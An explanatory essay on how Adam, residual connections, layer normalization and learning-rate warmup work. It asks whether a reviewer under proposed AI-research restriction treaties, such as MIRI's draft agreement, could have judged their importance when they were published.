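# Adam, layer normalization, residual connections and warmup: how a research review would have classified the techniques behind large AI models

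## Four training techniques and the question they raise

Between December 2014 and June 2017, researchers published four techniques for training artificial neural networks that later became standard in very large models: the Adam optimizer, residual connections, layer normalization and learning-rate warmup. Each changes a small part of how a network learns and takes a few lines of code. According to Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the company used versions of all four to train a language model with about a trillion parameters.

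The techniques also make a good test case for a problem in AI governance. Some proposed international agreements on AI would restrict research as well as hardware, so somebody would have to read new papers and decide which ones the restrictions cover. The importance of these four seems obvious now, but it is much less clear whether a careful reader could have seen it when they were published. The answer probably differs among the four, because some were more obscure than others. Networks with residual connections won a famous competition, and the paper that described them was celebrated at once. Warmup first appeared as a training detail in the same paper.

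### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters (or "weights", after the kind that makes up most of them). The function is made up of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its own parameters, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results and passes the new list to the next layer. The network takes in a picture or a stretch of text, converted into numbers, and produces an answer, such as a label for the picture or a probability for every possible next word. A network with more layers is deeper.

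Before training, the parameters are random and the answers are worthless. Training needs a number that measures how wrong the answers are, and that number is the loss. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, write the loss of a network with weights *w* as an average over a training set *X*:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} l(x, w)$$

Here *l(x, w)* is the loss on a single example *x*. The next ingredient is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter: how fast the loss would rise if the parameter rose slightly. Moving every parameter a little way against its slope should therefore lower the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every small move would cost far too much, so developers take a random handful of examples, a batch *B* of size *n*, and use the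 average gradient over those:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x \in B} \nabla l(x, w_t)$$

The learning rate η sets how large each update is. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It is the simplest example of an optimizer, a rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters.

A toy example shows why the learning rate matters so much. A "network" with one parameter, *w*, predicts *y* as *w* times *x*. Its only training example is *x* = 2, *y* = 6, so the right value of *w* is 3. If *w* starts at 1 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 16 and its slope is −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves *w* to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.64. With a learning rate of 0.3, the same step overshoots to 5.8 and the loss rises to about 31. The next step overshoots in the other direction, the loss reaches about 61, and it keeps growing. Researchers say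 that such a run diverges. Here it diverges because the steps are too long for the slope, not because of a problem with the data or the model.

Several things complicate training in real networks. The best step size can differ between parameters and change during training. Each batch is only a sample of the data, so the gradient is noisy. In a deep network, the gradient also passes back through every layer, and the repeated multiplication can shrink it to almost nothing or make it extremely large.

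### The size of a run

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation on a pair of numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced residual connections in their now standard form, gives enough detail to estimate the total. Its deepest network for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labeled training photographs, has 152 layers and needs 11.3 billion multiply-adds to process one picture. Training used batches of 256 pictures for up to 600,000 steps, which comes to about 154 million pictures, or 120 passes through the collection. A multiply-add is two operations, and training takes roughly three times as many operations as running the network, because calculating the gradients takes about twice as many as the forward pass. The total is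 about 10^19 FLOP.

That is tiny by current standards. For a language model, multiplying the same factor of six (two operations, three times over) by the number of parameters in use and the number of training tokens, or word fragments, gives a rough figure. Microsoft AI's model uses about 35 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token, and its main training phase covered 30 trillion tokens, so the total is around 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some fifty million times as much as the 152-layer run. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

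Anyone who judged these papers when they came out saw experiments many orders of magnitude smaller than the training runs that now depend on their techniques.

### The four techniques

*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, December 2014) proposed an optimizer that keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to give every parameter its own step size. In December 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the residual connection, which adds the input of a few layers to their output, so that those layers have to learn only a change. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, July 2016) described a way to rescale the values inside a layer to a fixed mean and spread, separately for each training example, and then apply a learned scale and shift. Warmup means starting with a small learning rate and raising it over the first steps. Kaiming He and colleagues used it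 in 2015, and Goyal and colleagues turned it into a systematic method in June 2017.

The techniques came from a small group of researchers. Jimmy Lei Ba co-wrote the Adam and layer normalization papers, and Kaiming He co-wrote the residual network paper and the 2017 warmup paper.

The reception of the four techniques varied. Kaiming He and colleagues won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with a combination of six residual networks that had an error rate of 3.57%. They also won that year's ImageNet detection and localization contests, and two contests on COCO, another image collection. Reviewers would almost certainly have known about the paper, whatever they decided to do about it.

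Warmup, by contrast, started as a couple of sentences in the same paper, about a side experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. A 110-layer network was slow to start learning at the normal learning rate of 0.1, so the researchers trained it at 0.01 for about 400 steps and then returned to 0.1. A footnote adds that the network reached similar accuracy without warmup, which, taken at face value, suggests that warmup did not matter much.

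The purpose of warmup was much clearer eighteen months later, so if the technique was ever overlooked, it was for about that long. Goyal and colleagues opened their paper with "Scale matters" and used warmup to train a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet in one hour with 256 graphics processors (GPUs), where the original setup took 29 hours on eight. By September 2017, *ImageNet Training in Minutes* listed warmup as one of two state-of-the-art techniques for training with large batches, credited it to Goyal and colleagues, and explained that it keeps training from diverging at the start.

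Adam and layer normalization fall somewhere in between. Kingma and Ba wrote in their abstract that Adam was "well suited for problems that are large in terms of data and/or parameters", which would probably have interested a reviewer concerned with scale, but they tested it on modest problems such as handwritten digits and movie reviews. Other researchers adopted it quickly. By July 2016 Ba and colleagues were using Adam in at least four of their six main experiments, while the image-recognition papers by He and Goyal stayed with SGD. The stated goal of layer normalization was to shorten training time. Ba and colleagues mentioned "extremely large distributed models" in their introduction as a case where the older method, batch normalization, would not work. But their experiments centered on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, and batch normalization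 did better in preliminary tests on image networks.

### The reviewer's question

Suppose a review regime, meaning a body with rules for deciding which research may go ahead or be published, receives a paper. The reviewer has to decide, using only what people knew at the time of publication, whether the paper advances AI capability, meaning what AI systems can do and how well they do it.

The hard part is judging the techniques only by what people knew at the time. Nobody in 2014 could have known which optimizer a trillion-parameter model would use in 2026. The four are also famous because they survived, and a reviewer at the time would have seen them among many others. Kingma and Ba's discussion of related work lists AdaGrad, RMSProp, AdaDelta, vSGD, a natural Newton method and the Sum-of-Functions Optimizer, all from 2010 to 2014. Adam was at least the seventh such method, and Kingma and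 Ba presented it as a way to combine the advantages of two earlier ones. A reviewer who would have stopped Adam on its abstract would presumably have had to stop several of the others too. Most of those turned out to matter much less, and judging only the four papers leaves them out.

A paper can advance capability in two ways. Some methods give better results on a run of the same size, and the paper's own tables show the gain. Others, called enabling techniques, matter mainly because they make larger or deeper training work at all, and their value may be close to invisible in an experiment small enough for a research paper. The footnote on warmup is an example. It was probably accurate for a network of 1.7 million parameters and a batch of 128 images, but Goyal and colleagues used batches of 8,192 and correspondingly high learning rates, and the early steps of training caused real difficulty.

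### Three meanings of "necessary"

People who bring up these four techniques often say they were necessary for large-scale AI. That claim can mean at least three things, with very different consequences for a reviewer.

On the strict reading, no large model trains without the technique. This is a claim about every possible alternative, so experiments can support it but hardly ever prove it. A failed run shows only that one network, with one set of other choices, did not learn. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their deep networks without residual connections for three times as many steps, and the extra layers still made the results worse. That makes it less likely that longer training would have been enough, but it does not rule out that a better starting point for the parameters or a different optimizer would have worked.

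A weaker reading is that training without the technique takes more compute, which researchers can measure. Microsoft AI uses efficiency gain, which other researchers call compute-equivalent gain: how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one. A value of 1.3 means that the old method would need 30% more. If compute grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, a gain of 1.3 equals about two months of growth and a gain of 1,000 equals a little over four years. At a large enough gain, this reading becomes hard to distinguish from the strict one, since a method that needs a million times more compute is useless in practice. The gain can also change as runs grow. Microsoft AI warns that the apparent benefits of new methods often diminish with larger budgets. An enabling technique should do the opposite, with a small gain in a small run and a large one in a large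 run. A reviewer cannot tell from a measurement at one size which of these patterns a paper's technique follows.

Finally, "necessary" may mean only that the technique was the option in use at the time, and that others would have served. The papers themselves contain a fair amount of evidence for this reading. He and colleagues discuss highway networks, a concurrent design that also has paths around layers but puts adjustable gates on them. Ba and colleagues adapted batch normalization and compared their method with weight normalization. Later practice also offers some support. Microsoft AI trained with AdamW, a modified Adam, and replaced the original layer normalization with a simpler relative called RMSNorm. At least one recent model with 400 billion parameters dropped the Adam family altogether for an optimizer named Muon. But substitutes that exist in 2026 are weak evidence about what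 was available in 2016, because some of them came years later and their inventors had the originals to build on.

The difference between these readings matters because holding a paper back would have a different effect under each. If a technique is strictly necessary, keeping it secret blocks large models until somebody else finds it. If it saves compute, secrecy makes them more expensive, by an amount that can be estimated. If a substitute was about to appear anyway, the regime has suppressed a paper for a delay of perhaps a few months.

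A technique's category can also change with the circumstances. In Microsoft AI's main training phase, warmup covered about 12 billion of 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 90 of more than 200,000 steps at the company's batch size. The later phases, which continued from a trained model at much lower learning rates, used no warmup.

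## The rules proposed for restricting AI research

No government has a review regime for AI research yet, but several groups have drafted rules for one. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward such systems, possibly for decades. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

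An earlier version of the same text accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its wording on research is much broader, so a reviewer could reach opposite verdicts on the same paper under the two versions.

### Limits on training runs

The November 2025 draft restricts training runs and research separately. The limits on training are easier to apply because they are numerical. Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance approval, and a run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval or report. Further training of models that exist when the agreement takes effect has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Many of those models are free to download, so nobody could stop people from using them, but the drafters think governments could stop large modifications.

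Training the 152-layer image network of 2015 took about a thousandth of the computation set as the lower threshold, and training Microsoft AI's language model took about six times the upper one. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. They would take about two years to reach 10^24, and the draft does not allow larger clusters outside monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, says a well-funded university lab has a cluster of about this size. Most academic experiments on training methods would therefore probably stay below the lower threshold.

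The drafters call these numbers guesses. They would prefer to limit what trained systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a stand-in.

For a training run between the thresholds, the developer must provide all the training code, supervised access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The inspectors also check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the agreement's technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would maintain. An unlisted method in the code would count as evidence of forbidden research.

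The November version adds a whitelist. Developers can use a method in a monitored run only after the technical staff approve it, whereas the research rules allow any work that doesn't fall into a restricted category. A researcher could lawfully publish a new optimizer and use it in small runs, but developers would have to wait for approval before using it in runs above 10^22 FLOP.

That is a sensible precaution, but it creates a problem for enabling techniques. The benefit of such a technique may appear only in large runs, and nobody could try it in a large run until it was on the list. The staff would have to approve it on evidence from small runs, where it might look unimportant, or authorize a special test. The draft lets them make exceptions for activities they consider safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but it has no exception for testing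 whether a training method matters.

### Two wordings of the research rule

A reviewer of papers would use Article VIII, which defines Restricted Research. The November version of the definition has four categories. Two cover better ways to manufacture chips and more powerful or efficient chip designs. Another covers training methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds. The remaining category covers general improvements in training, which would include an optimizer or a new kind of layer.

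The book version of *Article VIII* has a corresponding category, but the two differ in nearly every element.

| | Book version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Methods covered | "methods used to create frontier models" | methods for training "general-purpose AI systems" |
| Gain in capability | any improvement | one that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligent performance |
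| Gain in efficiency | any improvement, in development, deployment or use | one that would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed for development |
| AI other than machine learning | all research | research that would materially advance toward superintelligence |
| Work on specific applications | no exemption | exempt if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities |

The biggest practical difference between the versions is how they treat the size of the gain. The book version has no minimum, so an optimizer that saves 1% of training compute is Restricted Research. Almost every paper on training methods reports some improvement in capability or efficiency, since that is usually the reason for publishing it. A reviewer could therefore classify most of them from the abstract, but the category covers most of the field, including much work that nobody would ever use.

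The November wording is narrower, but the reviewer has to estimate how large the gain will be, and the drafters don't put numbers on "significantly" or "dramatically". Their case for restricting research provides a rough yardstick. They cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and that the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, cut it 7.2-fold by itself, which they equate with around two years of ordinary progress. A reviewer could reasonably call a sevenfold compute-equivalent gain dramatic. A 1.3-fold gain probably does not qualify, and it is largely unclear from the wording whether a twofold or threefold gain does.

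Small gains also multiply. If twelve papers in a year each made training 10% more efficient, their combined effect would be a factor of about 3.1, roughly the annual trend that worries the drafters. A reviewer who applied the November wording to one paper at a time could pass all twelve. Scher and colleagues count this accumulation as one of the main risks of continued research, and their commentary on Article VIII is broader than the article itself. It extends the ban to any work that might make AI systems cheaper to train or more capable. A reviewer who followed the commentary would be applying roughly the book's version of the rule. The article would presumably prevail in a dispute, but the mismatch suggests that the drafters had not settled how narrow they wanted the rule to be.

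*Article II* of the book version defines the methods covered by listing architectures, optimizers, tokenizer methods (ways of cutting text into fragments), data curation, data generation, parallelism strategies and training algorithms. It leaves out anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. A new optimizer or layer design is clearly the kind of method the definition covers.

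The November report keeps the definition, but its Article VIII refers to methods for training instead of using the defined phrase. An optimizer is clearly a training method, but a determined author could argue that a layer design is part of the model and therefore not one. The drafters almost certainly did not intend that reading, because the commentary on the article uses the transformer, an architecture, as its example of a dangerous advance. Restoring the defined phrase would remove the ambiguity.

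The words "general-purpose" and the exemption for specific applications could cause more trouble. Researchers often demonstrate a general method on one narrow task, such as labeling photographs or translating sentences, because it is an easy way to measure the method. The exemption depends on whether the work advances general cognitive capabilities, which the paper's experiments may not show, so the reviewer has to consider whether the method would also work on other tasks.

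Both versions require a forecast, because both depend on what an improvement "would" do. Under the book version, a measured gain in a small experiment is usually enough to classify a technique, but the November wording requires a prediction about much larger systems. Either rule could miss an enabling technique whose paper reports no gain at the size tested.

MIRI kept the narrow wording in its 2026 summary, so it is the better guide to what the organization currently proposes.

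### Controlled and Banned Research

The draft agreement's Research Controls division, with one representative from each member country, then classifies all Restricted Research as either Controlled Research or Banned Research. Governments must monitor Controlled Research and make it available to the division for review. Nobody may carry out Banned Research, and member countries must not help with it in any way, including by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

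The ban on publishing applies only to the Banned category, so Article VIII would not stop a Controlled paper from appearing in a journal. Whether a paper can be published depends on which of the two categories it is in, but neither version of the treaty gives a criterion for choosing between them. The drafters leave that choice to the division. They expect annexes to fill in many details, and this criterion would have to be one of them.

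Article VIII also does not generally require researchers to submit papers before publication. A researcher who is unsure can ask the division, which must answer questions about where the boundaries lie. One who is confident that a paper is harmless can publish it and risk a penalty. A regime that required a reviewer to read each paper beforehand would need to add a submission rule and a deadline for decisions, because a year-long review has much the same effect as a temporary ban.

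The division can propose new boundaries as conditions change, or when a researcher or a government asks. The Executive Council has final authority. Its first members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. When a delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical staff can change the boundary at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either government could therefore let an emergency restriction lapse or block a proposal to relax the rules.

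Article IX assigns enforcement to national agencies. Each country's agency would keep in touch with researchers working near the boundary, explain the categories to them and punish violations. It would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. The channel matters for training methods because a useful trick can turn up as a detail in a project about something else.

The United States and China could check that other countries were complying by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. *Article IX* of the book version also allows monitoring of researchers' whereabouts, which the November version leaves out. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. An agency could plausibly know the first group individually,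 but reading everything the second group writes would be a much larger job.

### Proposals without a secrecy rule

Other drafters have tried to manage algorithmic progress without deciding which papers to suppress. One earlier draft treaty would impose a global compute cap, initially 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21 FLOP. Its definition of "algorithmic improvement" is about as broad as the book version's, covering any advance in algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that improves capability or reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI.

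However, the rest of that treaty doesn't restrict research that meets the definition. It deals with better algorithms by reviewing the compute cap at least once a year, on the grounds that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Officials would not have to judge individual papers. They would still need to know how much more a given amount of compute could achieve, but they could measure the combined effect of many papers afterwards. Because the measurement would come afterwards, the reviews would not protect against a single very large improvement between them.

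*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, relies on openness. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher, said in Axios' *First look* at the plan that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

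Under the plan, frontier training and experiments take place in data centers that both governments can inspect. Algorithms, code and documentation become public almost immediately, while model weights, much of the training data and some other sensitive details stay inside the data centers. The plan has no standing list of restricted topics. If either government objects to a company's line of work, the two countries discuss it and may agree on a ban.

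The plan also calls for most progress to come from larger training runs and less from better algorithms, because outsiders can count chips, while an idea can't be withdrawn once it is known. A footnote classifies new architectures and better optimization algorithms as progress that spreads easily. It classifies large libraries of training environments, software designed around particular chips, and algorithms that depend on scale as harder to pass on. The plan recommends steering companies toward this second group.

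But a technique can belong to both groups. An optimizer, for example, takes a few lines of code, so anyone can copy it, but its advantage may appear only in very large runs. The footnote doesn't make clear what a reviewer should do with such a technique.

By the plan's very rough estimate, about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with about 14% under its strictest form of secrecy, which would confine researchers to a secure site. The plan still favors transparency because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects. Outside experts can check a company's safety arguments only if they can see its methods, and companies have less reason to race for algorithms that they cannot keep to themselves.

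Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A has reviewers assess papers that are already public. A ban can therefore stop only further work on the technique or its use in data centers that the governments can inspect. A mistaken approval is easier to notice, because every other expert can read the same paper. But if the technique turns out to be dangerous, secret projects will already have it.

### The legal precedents

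Scher and colleagues cite several existing laws to show that governments can restrict knowledge as well as objects. They add that a precedent shows a mechanism is feasible but doesn't show that it would be effective for AI. The laws differ in what triggers them, which affects how much they would help a reviewer.

The most sweeping is the doctrine known as "born secret". The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a class of information secret by default, including "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons". The information remained secret until the Atomic Energy Commission, which the act created, decided that publishing it would do no harm. The rule applied even to ideas that private citizens worked out themselves. A 1954 revision let the government share some of the data with private companies so that a civilian nuclear industry could develop.

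It remains unsettled whether the "born secret" doctrine, which treats information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it is created, is constitutional. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech. A law that treated new training methods the same way would face the same objection in the United States, and probably a stronger one, because AI researchers have published their methods openly for decades.

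Nuclear secrecy depends on a document's subject matter, while MIRI's rule for training methods depends on the effect of the work. A trained reader can usually tell whether a document describes the design of a bomb without working out whether the design is any good. Under MIRI's rule, the reader must judge how much difference a method will make. The whitelist is closer to the nuclear model because it prohibits methods unless officials grant an exception, but it governs the use of methods in large runs, not their publication.

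The drafters also cite "deemed exports". Under US export control law, sharing a controlled technology with a foreign person can count as exporting it, even in an American laboratory, and the organization sharing it then needs a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. This shows that a government can regulate how people share know-how. The rule would have limited effect on ordinary research papers, because US export rules generally exempt information that researchers publish openly or intend to publish. It also requires officials to decide beforehand which technologies to control.

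The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military exports, are an example closer to software. Until 1996 the US government classified cryptographic techniques as a "defense article" under these regulations, which held back private companies from developing and using the techniques. As in machine learning, the valuable part of cryptography is often a short piece of mathematics. Cryptography was also a recognizable subject, so officials did not have to judge how important each new cipher would become.

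Secrecy orders on patents come closest to review before publication, because officials assess a specific invention before the public sees it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US agencies can examine new patent applications and order an inventor to keep an invention secret if disclosure would threaten national security. An order can stop the inventor from publishing or even using the invention, and agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography over the decades. But the procedure starts only when someone applies for a patent, so a researcher who posts a paper online without applying never goes through it.

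Scientists have also restricted their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The biologists could name those experiments in advance because the hazard came from the material, whereas the hazard of a training method would come from the models developers later built with it, at a size the original researchers may never have tried.

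### The law in December 2026

As of December 2026, no country appears to require officials to review a training method before its inventors publish it. Laws and bills on advanced AI mostly cover models and the companies that build them, with requirements such as safety plans, incident reports and testing. Secrecy and export laws could in principle restrict a particular method, for instance through a secrecy order on a patent application, but they were not written to screen machine learning papers.

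Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with joint commitments and transparency measures between the United States and China. Binding limits on training and research would come much later. They suggest that governments wanting to act at home sooner start with the publication and funding of research. A government that took this advice would need people who could judge papers long before it had a treaty to enforce.

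## Residual connections and the depth of networks

Residual connections are probably the easiest of the four techniques to judge from their own paper, because Kaiming He and colleagues started from a failure they could measure. By 2015 the leading ImageNet networks had 16 to 30 layers, and accuracy had generally improved as researchers added more. Past a certain depth, however, accuracy got worse in plain networks, which are simple stacks of layers. On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, on both the training and test images.

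The training error rules out overfitting, the most obvious explanation. An overfitted network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, but the 56-layer network did worse than the 20-layer one on both. Copying the 20 trained layers and setting the other 36 to pass their input through unchanged would give a 56-layer network as good as the 20-layer one. Training did not find that solution or anything equally good.

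### Learning a change to the input

A residual connection makes passing the input through the default. Suppose a block of two or three layers receives a list of numbers *x*. In a plain network the block has to produce the whole output. In a residual network it computes only a change, *F(x)*, and the network adds the input back:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

If a block works best by passing its input through unchanged, training only has to push its weights toward zero. That should be much easier than getting several nonlinear layers to reproduce their input. The addition needs no extra parameters and almost no computation, so He and colleagues could compare plain and residual networks of the same size. They also found that layer outputs generally varied less in residual networks than in plain ones, and less still in deeper residual networks, which suggests that each block made only a small adjustment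 to its input.

The added path also helps the gradient. Three months after the original paper, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out why. If *x* with subscript *l* is the input to block *l*, then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$$

Substituting this formula into itself repeatedly gives the input to any later block *L* as a sum:

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F(x_i)$$

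Training needs the slope of the loss, here *E*, with respect to the earlier input. By the chain rule, this is the slope at block *L* times the rate at which the later input changes with the earlier one:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F(x_i)\right)$$

The 1 comes from the added input, so the gradient at block *L* reaches block *l* unchanged, in addition to the gradient that comes back through the layers. A plain network has no such term, and its gradient is a product with one factor per layer.

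For example, suppose each of 100 plain layers multiplies a signal by 0.9. About 0.00003 of the signal remains at the end, and the first layers barely learn. With a path added around each layer, and a small slope of 0.01 from the layer itself, each step multiplies the signal by 1.01, and after 100 steps it is about 2.7 times its original size. If the layers contributed nothing, the signal would arrive unchanged.

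Even with this path, the signal can shrink or grow too much. If every layer learned a slope of −0.1, each step would multiply the signal by 0.9, and over many layers the sum in the formula would come to almost exactly −1 and cancel the direct term. He and colleagues considered this unlikely to happen for every example in a batch at once. Growth is the more serious problem. If every layer kept its original slope of 0.9 and the network added the input on top, each step would multiply the signal by 1.9, making it nearly 10^28 times larger after 100 steps. Residual networks therefore need something else, such as normalization or careful starting values, to keep the learned part small.

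The path must also pass the input through unchanged. If it multiplies the input by 0.9 in each of 100 blocks, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.9^100 and the advantage disappears. Kaiming He and colleagues tested several altered paths on CIFAR-10 in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks and took the median of five runs. They counted a test error above 20% as a failure.

| Path around each block | Learned part *F(x)* | Test error |
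|---|---|---|
| Input unchanged | unchanged | 6.61% |
| No path (plain network) | unchanged | failed |
| Input halved | unchanged | failed |
| Input halved | halved | 12.35% |
| Adjustable gate, best setting | opposite gate | 8.70% |
| Adjustable gate, best setting | unchanged | 6.91% |

Halving the input 54 times leaves about 6 × 10^−17 of it, so the second failure is unsurprising. The result for the gate on the path alone is more informative. A network with such gates has extra parameters and can imitate one with an unchanged path, so in principle it should do at least as well. Its training error was higher, which suggests that the difficulty was in finding a good solution, as with the 56-layer plain network.

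It is less clear that vanishing gradients caused the original failure. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues called this unlikely, because their plain networks used batch normalization and they had checked that the gradients kept a healthy size. They guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly and left the reason to future work.

### Results and reception

On ImageNet, the benefit of residual connections depended on depth. With 18 layers, the plain network's first guess was wrong for 27.94% of pictures and the residual network's for 27.88%, though the residual network learned faster at the start. With 34 layers, the plain network's error rose to 28.54%, while the residual network's fell to 25.03%. Both 34-layer networks had the same number of parameters and needed 3.6 billion multiply-adds per picture.

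A reviewer who saw only the 18-layer results would have concluded that residual connections hardly mattered. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" reports results for both 18 and 34 layers, so its tables already show the pattern expected of an enabling technique, although over a very small range of sizes.

Their 152-layer network was eight times as deep as VGG, a leading design from the previous year, but needed less computation. On its own, it left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 4.49% of ImageNet's validation images. This top-5 error was lower than every earlier result, including those from several networks combined. The group won the contest with a combination of networks that had a top-5 error of 3.57%, compared with 6.66% for the best 2014 entry in their comparison.

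The technique also worked outside the contest's main task. When He and colleagues replaced VGG with a 101-layer residual network in a system for locating objects, the system's score on COCO rose by 28%. MIRI's exemption for specific applications is relevant because every experiment in the paper involved pictures, but He and colleagues wrote that they expected the principle to apply to problems other than vision.

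The researchers also tested a 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10. It trained without difficulty, reaching a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, worse than the 6.43% of the 110-layer network in which warmup first appeared. They blamed overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 small training images. Three months later they moved the normalization and the nonlinear function inside the learned branch, so that the main path contained only addition. A 1,001-layer network built this way had a test error of 4.62%.

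Other researchers accepted the results quickly but disagreed about the reasons. In November 2016, Hardt and Ma's *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* described the "immense success" of residual networks and proved that a linear version has no bad local optima, meaning no settings that are better than all nearby ones but worse than the best overall. Real networks are not linear, so the proof is only suggestive. According to *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017), a clear understanding of the benefit had been lacking, and part of it comes from removing places where some of the network's units become redundant and learning slows. The evidence that residual connections worked was therefore much stronger than any explanation of why they worked.

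### Highway networks

Seven months before the residual network paper, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, described a closely related design. Each layer computes a transformed version of its input, *H(x)*, and a gate, *T(x)*, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The gate decides how much of each to pass on:

$$y = H(x) \cdot T(x) + x \cdot (1 - T(x))$$

When the gate is near 0, the layer copies its input, and when the gate is near 1, it behaves like a plain layer. The researchers borrowed the idea from long short-term memory, a recurrent network that uses gates to preserve information over time. They set the gates to start nearly closed, so an untrained network mostly passes its input along.

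Highway networks solved much the same problem as residual connections. *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, July 2015) compared plain and highway networks of 10 to 100 layers on handwritten digits, after a random search of 100 settings for each. The 100-layer highway network's loss was more than 100 times lower than that of a plain network of similar size. Training did not stall in pilot runs with over 1,000 layers.

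Residual networks still performed better on the tasks people cared about. On CIFAR-10, a 19-layer highway network with 2.3 million parameters had an error of 7.54%, while a 32-layer residual network reached 7.51% with a fifth as many parameters. Kaiming He and colleagues noted that highway networks had not shown accuracy gains beyond 100 layers.

The formula suggests that the reason is a trade-off between preserving the input and letting each layer contribute. A gate that starts at 0.0025, the best starting value in the 2016 tests, passes along about 87% of the input after 54 blocks, but it also multiplies each layer's own contribution by 0.0025, so the layers have little influence at first. A residual connection keeps both terms at full strength. The inventors of the residual design ran the 2016 comparison, which is a reason for some caution, although they did search for good gate settings.

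Residual networks are essentially highway networks without the gates. If a review regime had suppressed the residual network paper in December 2015, the highway papers would still have been public, with working examples and published code, and other researchers might well have tried removing the gates within months. To stop the idea, a reviewer would have had to catch it in May 2015, when the evidence was a short workshop paper on handwritten digits and small images.

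### Training without the added path

Residual connections became more important with the transformer, introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. Each of its blocks contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes every token separately. Attention replaces each token's list with a weighted average over the tokens available to it, using positive weights that add up to one. A residual connection runs around both the attention layer and the small network.

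Repeated averaging tends to make things alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that in a network made only of attention layers, without residual connections, the outputs for all tokens approach the same list of numbers as depth grows. Researchers call this rank collapse. In their bound, each layer roughly cubes whatever difference remains between tokens. Leaving out the constants, a difference of 0.5 would fall to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. The decline is this fast because similar tokens also receive similar weights, so their averages are nearly the same.

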